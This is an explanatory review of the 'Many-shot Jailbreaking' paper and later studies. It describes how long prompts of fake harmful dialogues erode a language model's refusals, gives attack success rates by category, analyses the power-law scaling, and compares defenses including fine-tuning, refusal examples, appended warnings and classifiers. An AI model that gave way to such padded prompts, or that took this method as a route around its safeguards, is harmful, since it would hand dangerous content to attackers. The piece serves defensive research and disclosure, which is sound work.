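# Defenses and responsible disclosure in the "Many-shot Jailbreaking" paper

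## The paper, the attack and how a defense is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way to make a large language model answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker fills one long prompt with fake dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Each fake dialogue is called a "shot". A safety-trained model will normally still refuse after a handful of shots, but often complies after a few hundred.

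The attack needs a longer prompt than most models could take in before 2023. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, according to the blog post that announced the attack, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024). The paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured what an attacker could do with the longer windows and how well several defenses worked.

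The paper has 34 authors, most of them at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic published the first version on 2 April 2024, after briefing other developers in confidence. A revised version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It reaches the same conclusions but omits the statement of who did what and adds a table of success rates.

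### How well the attack worked

Most of the tests ran on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. For the main one, the authors had a model without safety training write about 10,000 harmful questions, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude 2.0 itself, with about a dozen hand-labelled examples in its prompt, then served as the judge of whether each answer was a refusal or a harmful reply. On 2,000 answers that people had labelled by hand, this judge was right about 98% of the time. The attack success rate is the share of test questions that draw a harmful reply. Anil and colleagues reported these rates, among others:

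| Category | 1 shot | 8 shots | 16 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39% | 1.17% | 5.86% | 36.72% | 51.17% | 72.66% |
| Discrimination | 0.78% | 0.78% | 1.95% | 33.20% | 64.45% | 67.58% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 31.25% | 39.84% | 57.42% |
| Violence and hate | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 13.67% | 28.91% | 39.06% |

The numbers were already dated when the paper appeared, because Anthropic had released the Claude 3 family by then, and they don't show how often the attack works on a current model. The pattern still matters for the defenses. The attack almost never works with only a few shots, but its success rate then climbs steeply and does not level off, even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens.

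Claude 2.0 shared this flaw with models from other companies. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested it alongside OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and about 128 shots were enough to make all five give the harmful answers. This is arguably a weaker result than the one on deception, because yes/no questions are an easy target when one word counts as a success.

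A separate part of the team also repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, using 200 harmful behaviors. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of these behaviors. The best attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

### Who did the work

According to the contribution statement in the April version, Cem Anil conceived and led the project and ran the core experiments. Esin Durmus built the dataset of malicious questions. Rylan Schaeffer, Naomi Bashkansky and Samuel Svenningsen ran the experiments on the OpenAI, Meta and Mistral models. None of the three worked at Anthropic. The paper lists Bashkansky under Constellation and Harvard.

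Several contributors to "Many-shot Jailbreaking" worked on defenses. Francesco Mosconi developed and evaluated the Cautionary Warning Defense, which puts a written warning before and after the incoming prompt and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Jesse Mu ran the reinforcement learning experiments that trained a model against the attack itself. Mrinank Sharma also worked on mitigations, and Nina Rimsky (Nina Panickssery in the conference version) looked for alternatives to those in the paper.

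In *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, a page on his website, Schaeffer says he ran evaluations on open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral and helped Anil answer the reviewers. He calls himself "very much a middle author". If that account is complete, Bashkansky and Svenningsen did most of the OpenAI runs, though the contribution statement is not detailed enough to confirm this.

Bashkansky was a Harvard undergraduate at the time. The month before the paper came out, Harvard Magazine published *Strategic Planning* (2024), a profile that covers her work with a student AI safety group. She appears to have made no public comment on the paper, and her place on the author list is poor evidence that she shares every position Anthropic took on long prompts, defenses and publication.

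### The measure

A success rate is easy to understand but imprecise when successes are rare. Every figure in the table above is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 test questions per category, so 0.39% would be a single harmful reply. In the violence row, the count goes from none at one shot to one at eight shots and back to none at sixteen. These counts are too small to show whether the model's resistance was weakening, and a judge that errs 2% of the time adds to the uncertainty.

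Anil and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a second measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). They took a harmful answer written in advance and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer after a prompt with *n* shots. The NLL is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over many questions. A probability near 1 gives an NLL near 0, and the NLL rises as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so a higher NLL is safer.

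The negative log-likelihood (NLL) can reveal a large change in the probability of a harmful reply before anyone sees one. If the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, a test with 256 questions will almost certainly show zero harmful replies both times, while the NLL drops from about 20.7 to 13.8. Measuring it also takes little compute. A language model processes text from left to right, so one pass over a prompt with 100 question-and-answer pairs gives the NLL of each of the 100 answers, given everything before it. The measurement requires access to the model's probabilities, which Google DeepMind's models did not provide, so the paper has no results for those models.

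Changes in the NLL are more informative than its absolute value, because the NLL reflects the probability of one particular wording. A long answer has a tiny probability even when the model would readily give a harmful answer in other words. For the four categories in the table, the paper's plots put the NLL at roughly 400 to 560 over the first 64 shots. Taken literally, that means the model would never produce those answers, yet at 64 shots it gave harmful replies to more than a third of the deception questions.

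### The power law

The NLL changes in a regular way. On all the harmful tasks that the authors tested, it followed this formula:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of shots, and the other three quantities are constants that the authors fit to the data. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − α·log n

which is the equation of a straight line. Anyone who plots the NLL against the number of shots, with logarithmic scales on both axes, will see a line that slopes downward.

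C sets the line's intercept, which reflects how strongly the model resists when there are few shots or none. The exponent α sets the slope, or how fast additional shots reduce that resistance. When K is zero, each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α). K is a floor that the NLL never falls below, however many shots the attacker adds. On the plot, a positive K makes the line curve and level off.

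The authors often call the intercept the "zero-shot" resistance. This is slightly imprecise, because on logarithmic axes the line has height log C at one shot, and the formula has no finite value at zero shots. An appendix offers a variant, the bounded power law, that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. The variant gives a sensible value at zero shots and fits the first few shots better, but the simpler version is enough for judging defenses.

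A defense can act on any of the three constants, and they are not worth the same. An example with invented numbers makes the difference plain. Suppose that K is zero and that the model becomes dangerous once the NLL falls to some threshold t. Setting C·n^(−α) equal to t and solving for n gives the number of shots an attacker needs:

n = (C/t)^(1/α)

Let C be eight times t and let α be 0.5. The attacker then needs 8², or 64, shots.

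| Change (all numbers invented) | C/t | α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Double C | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Halve α | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| Raise K above t | any | any | the NLL never reaches t |

If C doubles, the attacker needs a prompt four times as long. Halving α squares the number of shots needed. If K is raised above the threshold, no prompt is long enough for the attack to succeed.

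Whether delaying the attack protects a model depends on the size of its context window. The longest prompts in the malicious-question tests had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the results table stops at 205 shots, which suggests about 340 tokens per shot. At that rate, 256 shots take about 87,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window. The 4,096 shots would need about 1.4 million tokens, which is too many for that window but would fit in one of ten million tokens, a size the paper already mentions.

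An attacker can also lower C. In the same invented example, halving C cuts the number of shots needed from 64 to 16. This is a practical concern, because "Many-shot Jailbreaking" found that combining the attack with another known jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. An attacker can therefore offset a defense that only raises C. The paper concludes that a lasting defense has to bring α close to zero or raise K, and the training methods it tested did not meet that standard.

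In both versions of the paper, the caption of the figure on ordinary safety training wrongly says that training will "decrease the intercept of the power law". The main text correctly says that the intercept increases, and the plots show the NLL lines moving up as training goes on. The mistake probably comes from thinking of the probability of a harmful answer, which does go down.

### Why the slope is hard to change

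Reducing α may also affect tasks unrelated to the attack. Anil and colleagues ran the same kind of measurement on six datasets unrelated to safety, including TriviaQA (trivia questions) and LogiQA (logic problems). They put worked examples in the prompt and tracked the NLL of the correct answer to the next question. As the number of examples grew, the NLL fell along the same kind of power law.

In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, and it is a large part of what makes language models useful. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" hypothesizes that the attack is simply in-context learning with harmful examples. The paper expects a trade-off because, if models learn from harmful and good examples through the same internal mechanism, a defense that stops a model from learning from the harmful ones may also make it worse at learning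 from the good ones.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is suggestive but not decisive, because two processes can follow curves of the same shape for different reasons. Model size provides further evidence. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so the models that learned faster from context were also jailbroken faster. This fits the hypothesis well. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" describes the result as worrying because it suggests that the problem gets worse as models grow.

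"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also presents a toy model to explain why a power law should appear. In it, a single attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier parts of the text) takes in something from each shot and averages the results. As with any average of random draws, more shots bring it closer to its long-run value. In the conference version, the attack's expected success rate therefore approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of shots. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. The April version derived an exponent of 1 for identical shots and 1/2 for shots that were only of the same kind. The paper leaves it to later work to check whether real models behave this way.

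Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) reported significant gains on a wide variety of harmless tasks when prompts contained hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a few. A developer who flattened the slope for every kind of example would lose those gains, so a good defense would flatten it only for harmful examples.

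## Training the model to resist

Anil and colleagues tested whether training could make models resist many-shot jailbreaking. They first examined the safety training that models already receive, then trained models on the attack itself. In both cases, the power law's intercept rose, but its exponent barely changed and K did not shift noticeably.

### Ordinary safety training

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training reinforces the higher-scoring ones. Claude 2.0 had gone through both stages, and the attack still worked on it. It was unclear whether more compute and data would help.

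Anil and colleagues ran the attack on snapshots saved during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used the deception questions and a second dataset, in which the fake assistant answers harmless questions with insults. In later snapshots the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers was higher, but additional shots still lowered it as fast as before. Reinforcement learning seems to have had the larger effect. On the insults data, the plotted NLLs run from about 100 to 120 during supervised fine-tuning and from about 100 to 160 during reinforcement learning.

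Reinforcement learning can raise the NLL of harmful responses without making a model safer, because it can concentrate probability on the model's most likely wordings and so raise the NLL of every other wording, harmful or not. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" checks for this by varying Claude 2.0's softmax temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them. The best of six temperatures lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so this effect explains little of the rise.

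"Many-shot Jailbreaking" acknowledges that a higher intercept may be enough for a model with a limited context window. A small exponent magnifies the effect of any change in C on the number of shots an attacker needs. The exponents here look small. During reinforcement learning on the insults data, the NLL stays within a factor of about 1.6 between 2 and 32 shots, which puts α below roughly 0.2 if K is zero. With an α of 0.1, if C rises by 20%, the attacker needs a prompt about six times as long.

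An attacker can cancel that gain by lowering C by a sixth, either by adding another jailbreak or, apparently, by relabeling the speakers in the fake dialogues. When Anil and colleagues tried other labels on Claude 2.0, the intercept changed substantially, the slope did not, and the attack seemed to get stronger. They suggest that the relabeled prompts looked less like the safety training data.

### Training on the attack itself

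For the targeted fine-tuning, Anil and colleagues built a dataset of many-shot prompts that always ended in a harmless answer. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations. They wanted a model that answers harmlessly whatever comes before, but can still make use of a long prompt. They trained on prompts with 1 to 10 shots and tested on prompts with 1 to 30, to see whether any protection carried over to longer attacks.

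As training went on, the model became less likely to give harmful answers when the prompt contained few harmful examples. Adding more examples still made harmful answers more likely, at about the same rate as before.

After enough training, the slope for harmless examples went to zero, meaning that adding more of them no longer made a harmless answer more likely. The model had already learned to give such answers without any examples. Training did not flatten the slope for the harmful behavior it was supposed to suppress.

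The targeted reinforcement learning started from a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The training mix was the usual one, except that attack prompts of up to 10 shots replaced the harmlessness prompts. The preference model penalized harmful answers. The intercept rose again, and the exponent did not change. Raising the share of attack prompts to as much as 50% of the mix made no qualitative difference.

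Reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of *harmless* answers, which supervised fine-tuning had not done. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" attributes this to the model's style drifting away from the wording of the test answers. The same drift could account for part of the rise in NLL on harmful answers, in which case the higher intercept overstates how much safer the model became.

A later experiment suggests one reason why safety training doesn't flatten the slope. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activations of two small open models on a fixed harmful question while adding up to 16 harmful examples. With each increase, the activations moved away from the region typical of harmful requests and closer to that of harmless ones. Safety training may make the activations start further from the harmless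 region without reducing how far the added examples move them. This is speculative, because the experiment did not compare models before and after safety training.

Anil and colleagues concluded that none of their training methods gave lasting protection. They did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of training could work, but expected it to be hard to find one that worked without making the model worse in other ways.

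Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments because the models and data are proprietary. The plots also have no error bars. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" argues that, on a fixed compute budget, showing the same trend on several datasets is worth more than precise numbers on one. That is reasonable, but it makes a small change in the exponent hard to rule out. A more serious limitation is that training stopped at 10 shots and testing at 30, while the attack on Claude 2.0 was most effective with a hundred shots or more. The evaluation of these models also used NLL, so the results do not show how often a specially trained model would give a harmful answer.

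### A study that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can change the slope after all. Nina Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The 2025 study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

The training set had about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks in which the fake assistant answered harmful questions (8 to 49 shots) or insulted the user (8 to 65 shots). Each attack ended with an appropriate answer, and the model was trained only on that answer, not on the harmful answers or insults before it. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational skills and in-context learning.

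Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defense that involves no training. Chat models use markers called role tags to separate the user's text from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip these tags from users' messages, which is called input sanitization. An attacker then has to invent other labels for the fake dialogues. Half of the attacks in the training set used invented labels, to prepare the model for this case.

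The tests used up to 48 shots. In the table below, each slope is the change in log NLL per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means the attack gets stronger as the prompt grows.

| Test set | Tag stripping | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
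| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With no defense, the slope on insults was also −0.013, so tag stripping had no effect there. On the three sets of harmful questions, the slopes were significantly steeper with no defense than with tag stripping. Fine-tuning eliminated the decline on three of the four sets. Oddly, the exception was the set closest to the training data, so the model had not simply memorized its training questions.

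The authors also had two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judge 100 answers per condition at the maximum prompt length, which was 28 shots for the third source and 48 for the rest. These are the shares that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate:

| Test set | No defense | Tag stripping | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
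| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo's figures were within three points of these, except for insults with tag stripping, where it approved 46%. So tag stripping alone did about as well as fine-tuning on harmful questions, but fine-tuning did better on insults.

The success of tag stripping is hard to reconcile with the 2024 finding that new labels seemed to strengthen the attack on Claude 2.0. The two models may react differently to unfamiliar labels. Ackerman and Panickssery also drew their labels at random from a list of plausible ones, and an attacker who searched for the most effective labels might do better. Tag stripping also fails when the attacker runs an open model on their own computer. Fine-tuning still applies there, but anyone with the weights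 can train the protection away.

### Side effects and longer prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the model with the flatter slope could still learn in context. They gave it a task it could only work out from examples, which was to turn a string of ones and zeros into a string of the words "odds" and "evens". The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from one artificial task and the training set contained similar puzzles.

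The training did not make the model overcautious. On 200 harmless requests that look harmful, it refused significantly less often than before, and it still refused requests that were actually harmful. Its score on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, stayed about the same. The one drawback appeared in long, friendly conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's answers in side-by-side comparisons. When they rated answers one at a time, they found no significant difference in appropriateness.

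Fine-tuning did not remove the slope everywhere, so "Many-shot Jailbreaking" estimates how many shots it would take for the protection to fail on the harmful questions from the training source. The paper estimates that jailbreaks on that set begin at an NLL of about 1.0 per token. At the fine-tuned model's slope, the NLL would reach that level at about 2^8, or 256, shots. Such a prompt would take about 32,000 tokens, which the paper describes as about four times the model's context window.

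That comparison is mistaken because the study puts the window at 8,192 tokens, but Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of 128,000. A prompt with 256 shots fits easily, and Chen and colleagues later ran attacks of that length on the same model. If the projection is right, the fine-tuned model would start to fail well within its real window. But the threshold is rough. With tag stripping alone, the NLL on this set had already fallen slightly below 1.0 at 48 shots, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 99% of the answers.

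### Why the studies disagree

No published study appears to have varied the differences between the two projects one at a time, so any explanation is an inference.

The two studies differ most visibly in the length of the attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on at most 48, so they never tested an attack longer than those in training. Their flat slopes may hold only for lengths covered in training. They acknowledge that the results could change with more shots, and suggest that training on longer attacks might then fix the problem.

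Length is probably only part of the explanation, because Anil and colleagues describe a line that moved up and kept its slope after the 2024 training. If length were the full explanation, the training should have flattened the line up to 10 shots, with the decline starting after that.

The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement either. The labels on the 2024 fine-tuning plots go up to 1,073 million, presumably tokens. The 2025 training set produced a larger change in slope even though it had at most 33 million tokens, with no more than 8,192 per example.

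Model size may matter. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, and the curve of an 8-billion-parameter model may be easier to flatten. Anthropic has not published the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't check this. The training data also differed, most obviously in the invented labels, which may have trained Llama to resist fake dialogues in any format.

A fairly small experiment would settle much of this. It would repeat the 2025 training with attacks capped at 10 shots, then test both versions of the model on attacks with several hundred shots. Until then, the 2024 result is best read as a finding about particular training runs, not as proof that fine-tuning can never change the exponent.

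### Other training methods and newer models

Training that targets a broader class of attacks seems to protect less well. Chen and colleagues tested two methods, MTSA and MUSE, that train a model to withstand attacks spread over several turns of conversation. On HarmBench, many-shot attacks succeeded against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 63.5% of the time. MTSA cut this to 28% and MUSE to 25%. MUSE also made the model overcautious, raising its refusal rate from 9% to 28% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can look unsafe.

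The undefended rates should be treated with some caution because the results for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, are inconsistent. The main results list 39.5% at 32 shots, but in a separate test of prompt length, the same model starts at 22% and reaches 39.5% only with longer prompts. At least one of these figures must be labeled with the wrong number of shots.

Larger models resisted the attack better in the same study. On HarmBench, it succeeded 10.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro at 32 shots. At 256 shots, it succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen with the number of shots. These rates are much lower than the 31% that "Many-shot Jailbreaking" reported for Claude 2.0 at 128 shots, though the two studies used different judges. But all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and success rates alone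 do not show whether their developers reduced the exponent or only raised the intercept.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) report in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never succeeded against GPT-5.4, a more recent model. They did not measure the exponent, and their prompts contained far fewer examples than a many-shot attack, so the result does not show how the model would respond to hundreds of examples.

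## Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A company that hosts a model can also edit incoming prompts without changing the model's weights, as it does when it strips role tags. Anil and colleagues tested two such defenses on Claude 2.0. One made little difference, and the other stopped almost every attack.

### The two defenses

In-Context Defense uses the same method as the attack, but the examples it places in the prompt show refusal instead of compliance. Wei, Wang and Wang proposed it in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). To test it, Anil and colleagues put 20 extra harmful questions to Claude 2.0, checked by hand that it had refused them, and placed the 20 question-and-refusal pairs before every attack prompt.

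Cautionary Warning Defense places warnings before and after the prompt, similar to the "self-reminders" that Xie and colleagues tested on ChatGPT in 2023. In the first warning, Anil and colleagues told Claude 2.0 that the next question might be a trick and that the model could refuse to answer. They added that the question might also be harmless, so the model should consider the intent before answering. The second warning was a one-sentence reminder to reply only if doing so did not conflict with the model's principles.

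The test used 256 harmful questions, attacks of 8 to 205 shots, and the same automated judge as before. At 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defense, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warnings. Results were similar for shorter attacks. Anil and colleagues noted that a defender might do better by adding more refusals as the attack gets longer, but considered it impractical to keep adjusting a defense to the attack's length.

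The paper is inconsistent about which questions these figures cover. The main text attributes them to the deception category, while the appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right. In the paper's results table, the undefended success rate at 205 shots is 72.66% for deception, nearly 12 points above the 61% reported here. The average over the four categories is about 59%, close enough to 61% that the difference could be chance.

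If so, the warnings worked on a broader range of questions than the main text implies. Two percent of 256 is about five answers. Even if all five were in one category, the attack would have succeeded on only about 8% of that category's questions, assuming the questions were split evenly across categories. The judge also mislabels about 2% of answers, so the true rate could be zero or somewhat higher than 2%.

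### What Anthropic announced

In its blog post, Anthropic attributes its best results to "classification and modification of the prompt before it is passed to the model". It says one such technique produced the drop from 61% to 2% "in one case". The paper covers only modification and has no results for a classifier that picks out suspicious prompts.

Anthropic compared its approach to its handling of election questions, where it identified relevant queries and added context. The comparison suggests that a classifier flags some prompts and only those get a warning. Most users would then be unaffected, but the defense would fail whenever the classifier missed an attack. Anthropic said it was watching for variations that might evade detection.

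The company also wrote that it had already put mitigations in place, but did not say which ones. The 2% comes from one experiment on Claude 2.0, so the models the public was using in April 2024 may have resisted the attack better or worse.

### What the 2% leaves open

Every question in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warnings made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests. They called for tests of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and Anthropic said it was still studying that trade-off for its models, including the Claude 3 family.

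The attack prompts were also the standard ones, with no changes to get around the warnings. A real attacker could keep rewording a prompt until it worked, or add a second jailbreak. The experiment did not test the warnings against either tactic.

The experiment also doesn't show how the warnings affected the power law, because Anil and colleagues reported only success rates for the two defenses. A rate that stays low up to 205 shots could reflect a smaller exponent, a higher floor K or a higher intercept, and measuring the negative log-likelihood would have helped to tell these cases apart. A higher intercept would only raise the number of shots the attack needs, and 205 shots fill only about 7% of a million-token window.

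### One refusal in the right place

Later work suggests why the warnings did so much better than the refusals. Chen and colleagues proposed a defense called SafeEnd, which adds a single fixed example to the prompt, a harmful question followed by a refusal. The example goes at the very end, after the attacker's real question. They also tried the same example at the start of the prompt and in the middle of the fake dialogues, and compared SafeEnd with a version of In-Context Defense that used ten refusals. These are the success rates of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions from HarmBench:

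| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% |
| In-Context Defense, ten refusals | 55.0% |
| One refusal in the middle | 42.5% |
| One refusal at the end (SafeEnd) | 4.2% |

In-Context Defense, with nine more refusals, did only 3 points better than a single refusal at the start. Moving that single refusal to the end gained almost 54 points. (Chen and colleagues label these as 32-shot results, but that label is doubtful, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B.)

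Position probably also explains much of the result on Claude 2.0. All 20 refusals came before the attack, whereas one of the two warnings came after it. Anil and colleagues did not test the warnings separately, so the first warning may also have helped, or an explicit instruction may be more effective than examples.

SafeEnd kept its advantage as the attacks got longer. Between 32 and 256 shots, the success rate never rose above 4.2% on Llama or 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. On the larger models Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, it stayed at or below 2.5%, compared with more than 10% at 256 shots without a defense. This suggests that SafeEnd does more than delay the attack, and the evidence is better than what the 2024 paper offers for the warnings, though both consist of success rates.

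Changing the prompt appears to have little effect on ordinary users. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, Llama's refusal rate went from 9.0% to 9.2%. On a similar set called OKTest, Qwen's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores on general and long-document benchmarks fell by less than one point.

The theory behind SafeEnd is less convincing than the results. Chen and colleagues argue that reading harmful examples changes a model's activations much as fine-tuning on those examples would. A refusal should then push the activations back:

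ΔZ ≈ ΔZ_harm + ΔZ_safe

Here ΔZ is the total shift in the activations at the attacker's question, and the other two terms are the shifts caused by the harmful examples and by the refusal. They suggest that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to map all sorts of harmful requests to the same narrow region of refusals.

But Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so text placed after the question cannot change the activations at the question. The formula therefore can't be literally true for an example at the end of the prompt. The refusal must act later, when the model starts to write its answer. The simplest explanation may be that the model tends to continue the last pattern in the prompt. It evidently does not just repeat the refusal, though, or its scores on harmless tasks would have collapsed.

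Chen and colleagues tested three other attacks, two of which, Crescendo and X-teaming, take several turns of conversation. SafeEnd cut the success rate of those two to 0.0% on all four models in the main comparison, even where it had been close to 100%. Oddly, the many-shot attacks SafeEnd was designed for still succeeded about 4% of the time, while these stronger attacks never did. All four attacks predate SafeEnd, so the results do not show what happens when an attacker knows that a refusal will follow the question.

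### How instructions fade in long prompts

Text at the start of a prompt can also lose its effect when everything between it and the final harmful request is harmless. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested this with system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a user's text. They inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak. Without this padding, two system prompts raised the share of attacks that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, withstood by 20 and 43 percentage points. The benefit shrank as the padding grew, and eventually the model did worse with a system prompt than without one.

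Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the distance grows. They cite a 2024 study in which Kenneth Li, Naomi Bashkansky and colleagues found that attention to system prompts decays over long dialogs.

Their alternative acts on the model's internal computation. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents that illustrate the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and trained a small add-on to the model on them. The add-on either adjusts some of the weights or adds a learned direction to the activations. To remove the effects of style, they trained a second add-on on similar documents without ethical content and subtracted it from the first. The resulting "constitutional adapter" applies at every token, so distance should not weaken it. It remained effective at all the padding lengths they tested.

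However, the adapters also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and reduced scores on coding and tool use. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the jailbreaks did not include many-shot attacks. Book text only puts distance between the instruction and the request, whereas hundreds of fake dialogues also teach the model to comply, so an adapter that withstands book text might not withstand a many-shot attack.

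The padding result weakens the case for the first warning in the Cautionary Warning Defense and for In-Context Defense. It has less bearing on the second warning, which is always right next to the answer. Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads, gives some idea of how well such closing text works. In a test reported in *MINE* (2026), where attackers adapted their injections, a "sandwich" defense, which repeats the user's instruction after the document, let through 16% of attacks on short documents and 40% on long ones. A simple reminder let through 61% and 98%. Text at the end may therefore work better than other prompt-based defenses but still become less effective as the prompt gets longer.

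*LongPIBench* (2026) reports a sharper decline. Several defenses that had stopped nearly all injections on short benchmarks failed on its long documents, in most cases against every attempt. Neither study concerns many-shot jailbreaking, but both are a reason to test any prompt-based defense at the full length of the context window.

### Classifiers outside the model

Anthropic's later published defenses rely more on classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier stops the answer if it flags it as harmful. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anil, Mosconi, Mu and Sharma worked on both this project and the 2024 paper.

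Sharma and colleagues say that the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, probably because it receives only the answer. The fake dialogues cannot influence the classifier, and a harmful answer looks the same whether the attacker used 5 shots or 500, so the slope of the model's own power law matters much less. To get past the classifier, an attacker has to disguise the answer, and adding more shots does not do that by itself.

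There is little direct evidence on many-shot attacks. In a bug-bounty program, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one found a jailbreak that worked on all ten, and many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful attacks. Its absence is weak evidence, though, without a count of how many participants tried it. The early version of the defense they tested was also far too strict for public use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

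A refined version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, was more practical. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automated jailbreaks drawn from several sources, including "Many-shot Jailbreaking". The success rate fell from 86% to below 5%, while refusals on Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. Comparable figures are missing for the 2024 warnings. The success rate combines all the techniques, so it doesn't show how often many-shot attacks succeeded. The classifiers also covered only weapons, whereas the 2024 tests included deception, discrimination and insults.

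*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks that disguised answers by making the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the answer looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the prompt. The paper's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computing power, the final system first screens every exchange by checking the model's own activations and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

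In the new design, the classifier now reads the fake dialogues in a many-shot attack too, and might be influenced by them. But a prompt containing hundreds of harmful answers should be easy to flag. The main results cover jailbreaks in general, with no separate figure for many-shot attacks, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

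## Telling other developers, then the public

Warnings and classifiers protect only the company that uses them. Experiments by Schaeffer, Bashkansky and Svenningsen had shown that many-shot jailbreaking also worked on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, so those companies needed to know about it too. Anthropic briefed other developers before it published the attack in April 2024.

### The briefing

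Nearly everything public about the briefing comes from a few sentences by Anthropic and the paper's authors. In its blog post, Anthropic wrote that it had briefed other AI developers in advance and had confidentially shared the details with many researchers at competing companies and in academia. The Broader Impacts statement in the April version of the paper does not mention this. In the NeurIPS version, Anil and colleagues added that, after discovering how effective the attack was, they held a "responsible disclosure meeting" with many providers of large language models and presented their findings, including those on mitigations. If the results for the written warnings were ready by then, the other companies learned of a defense they could try immediately.

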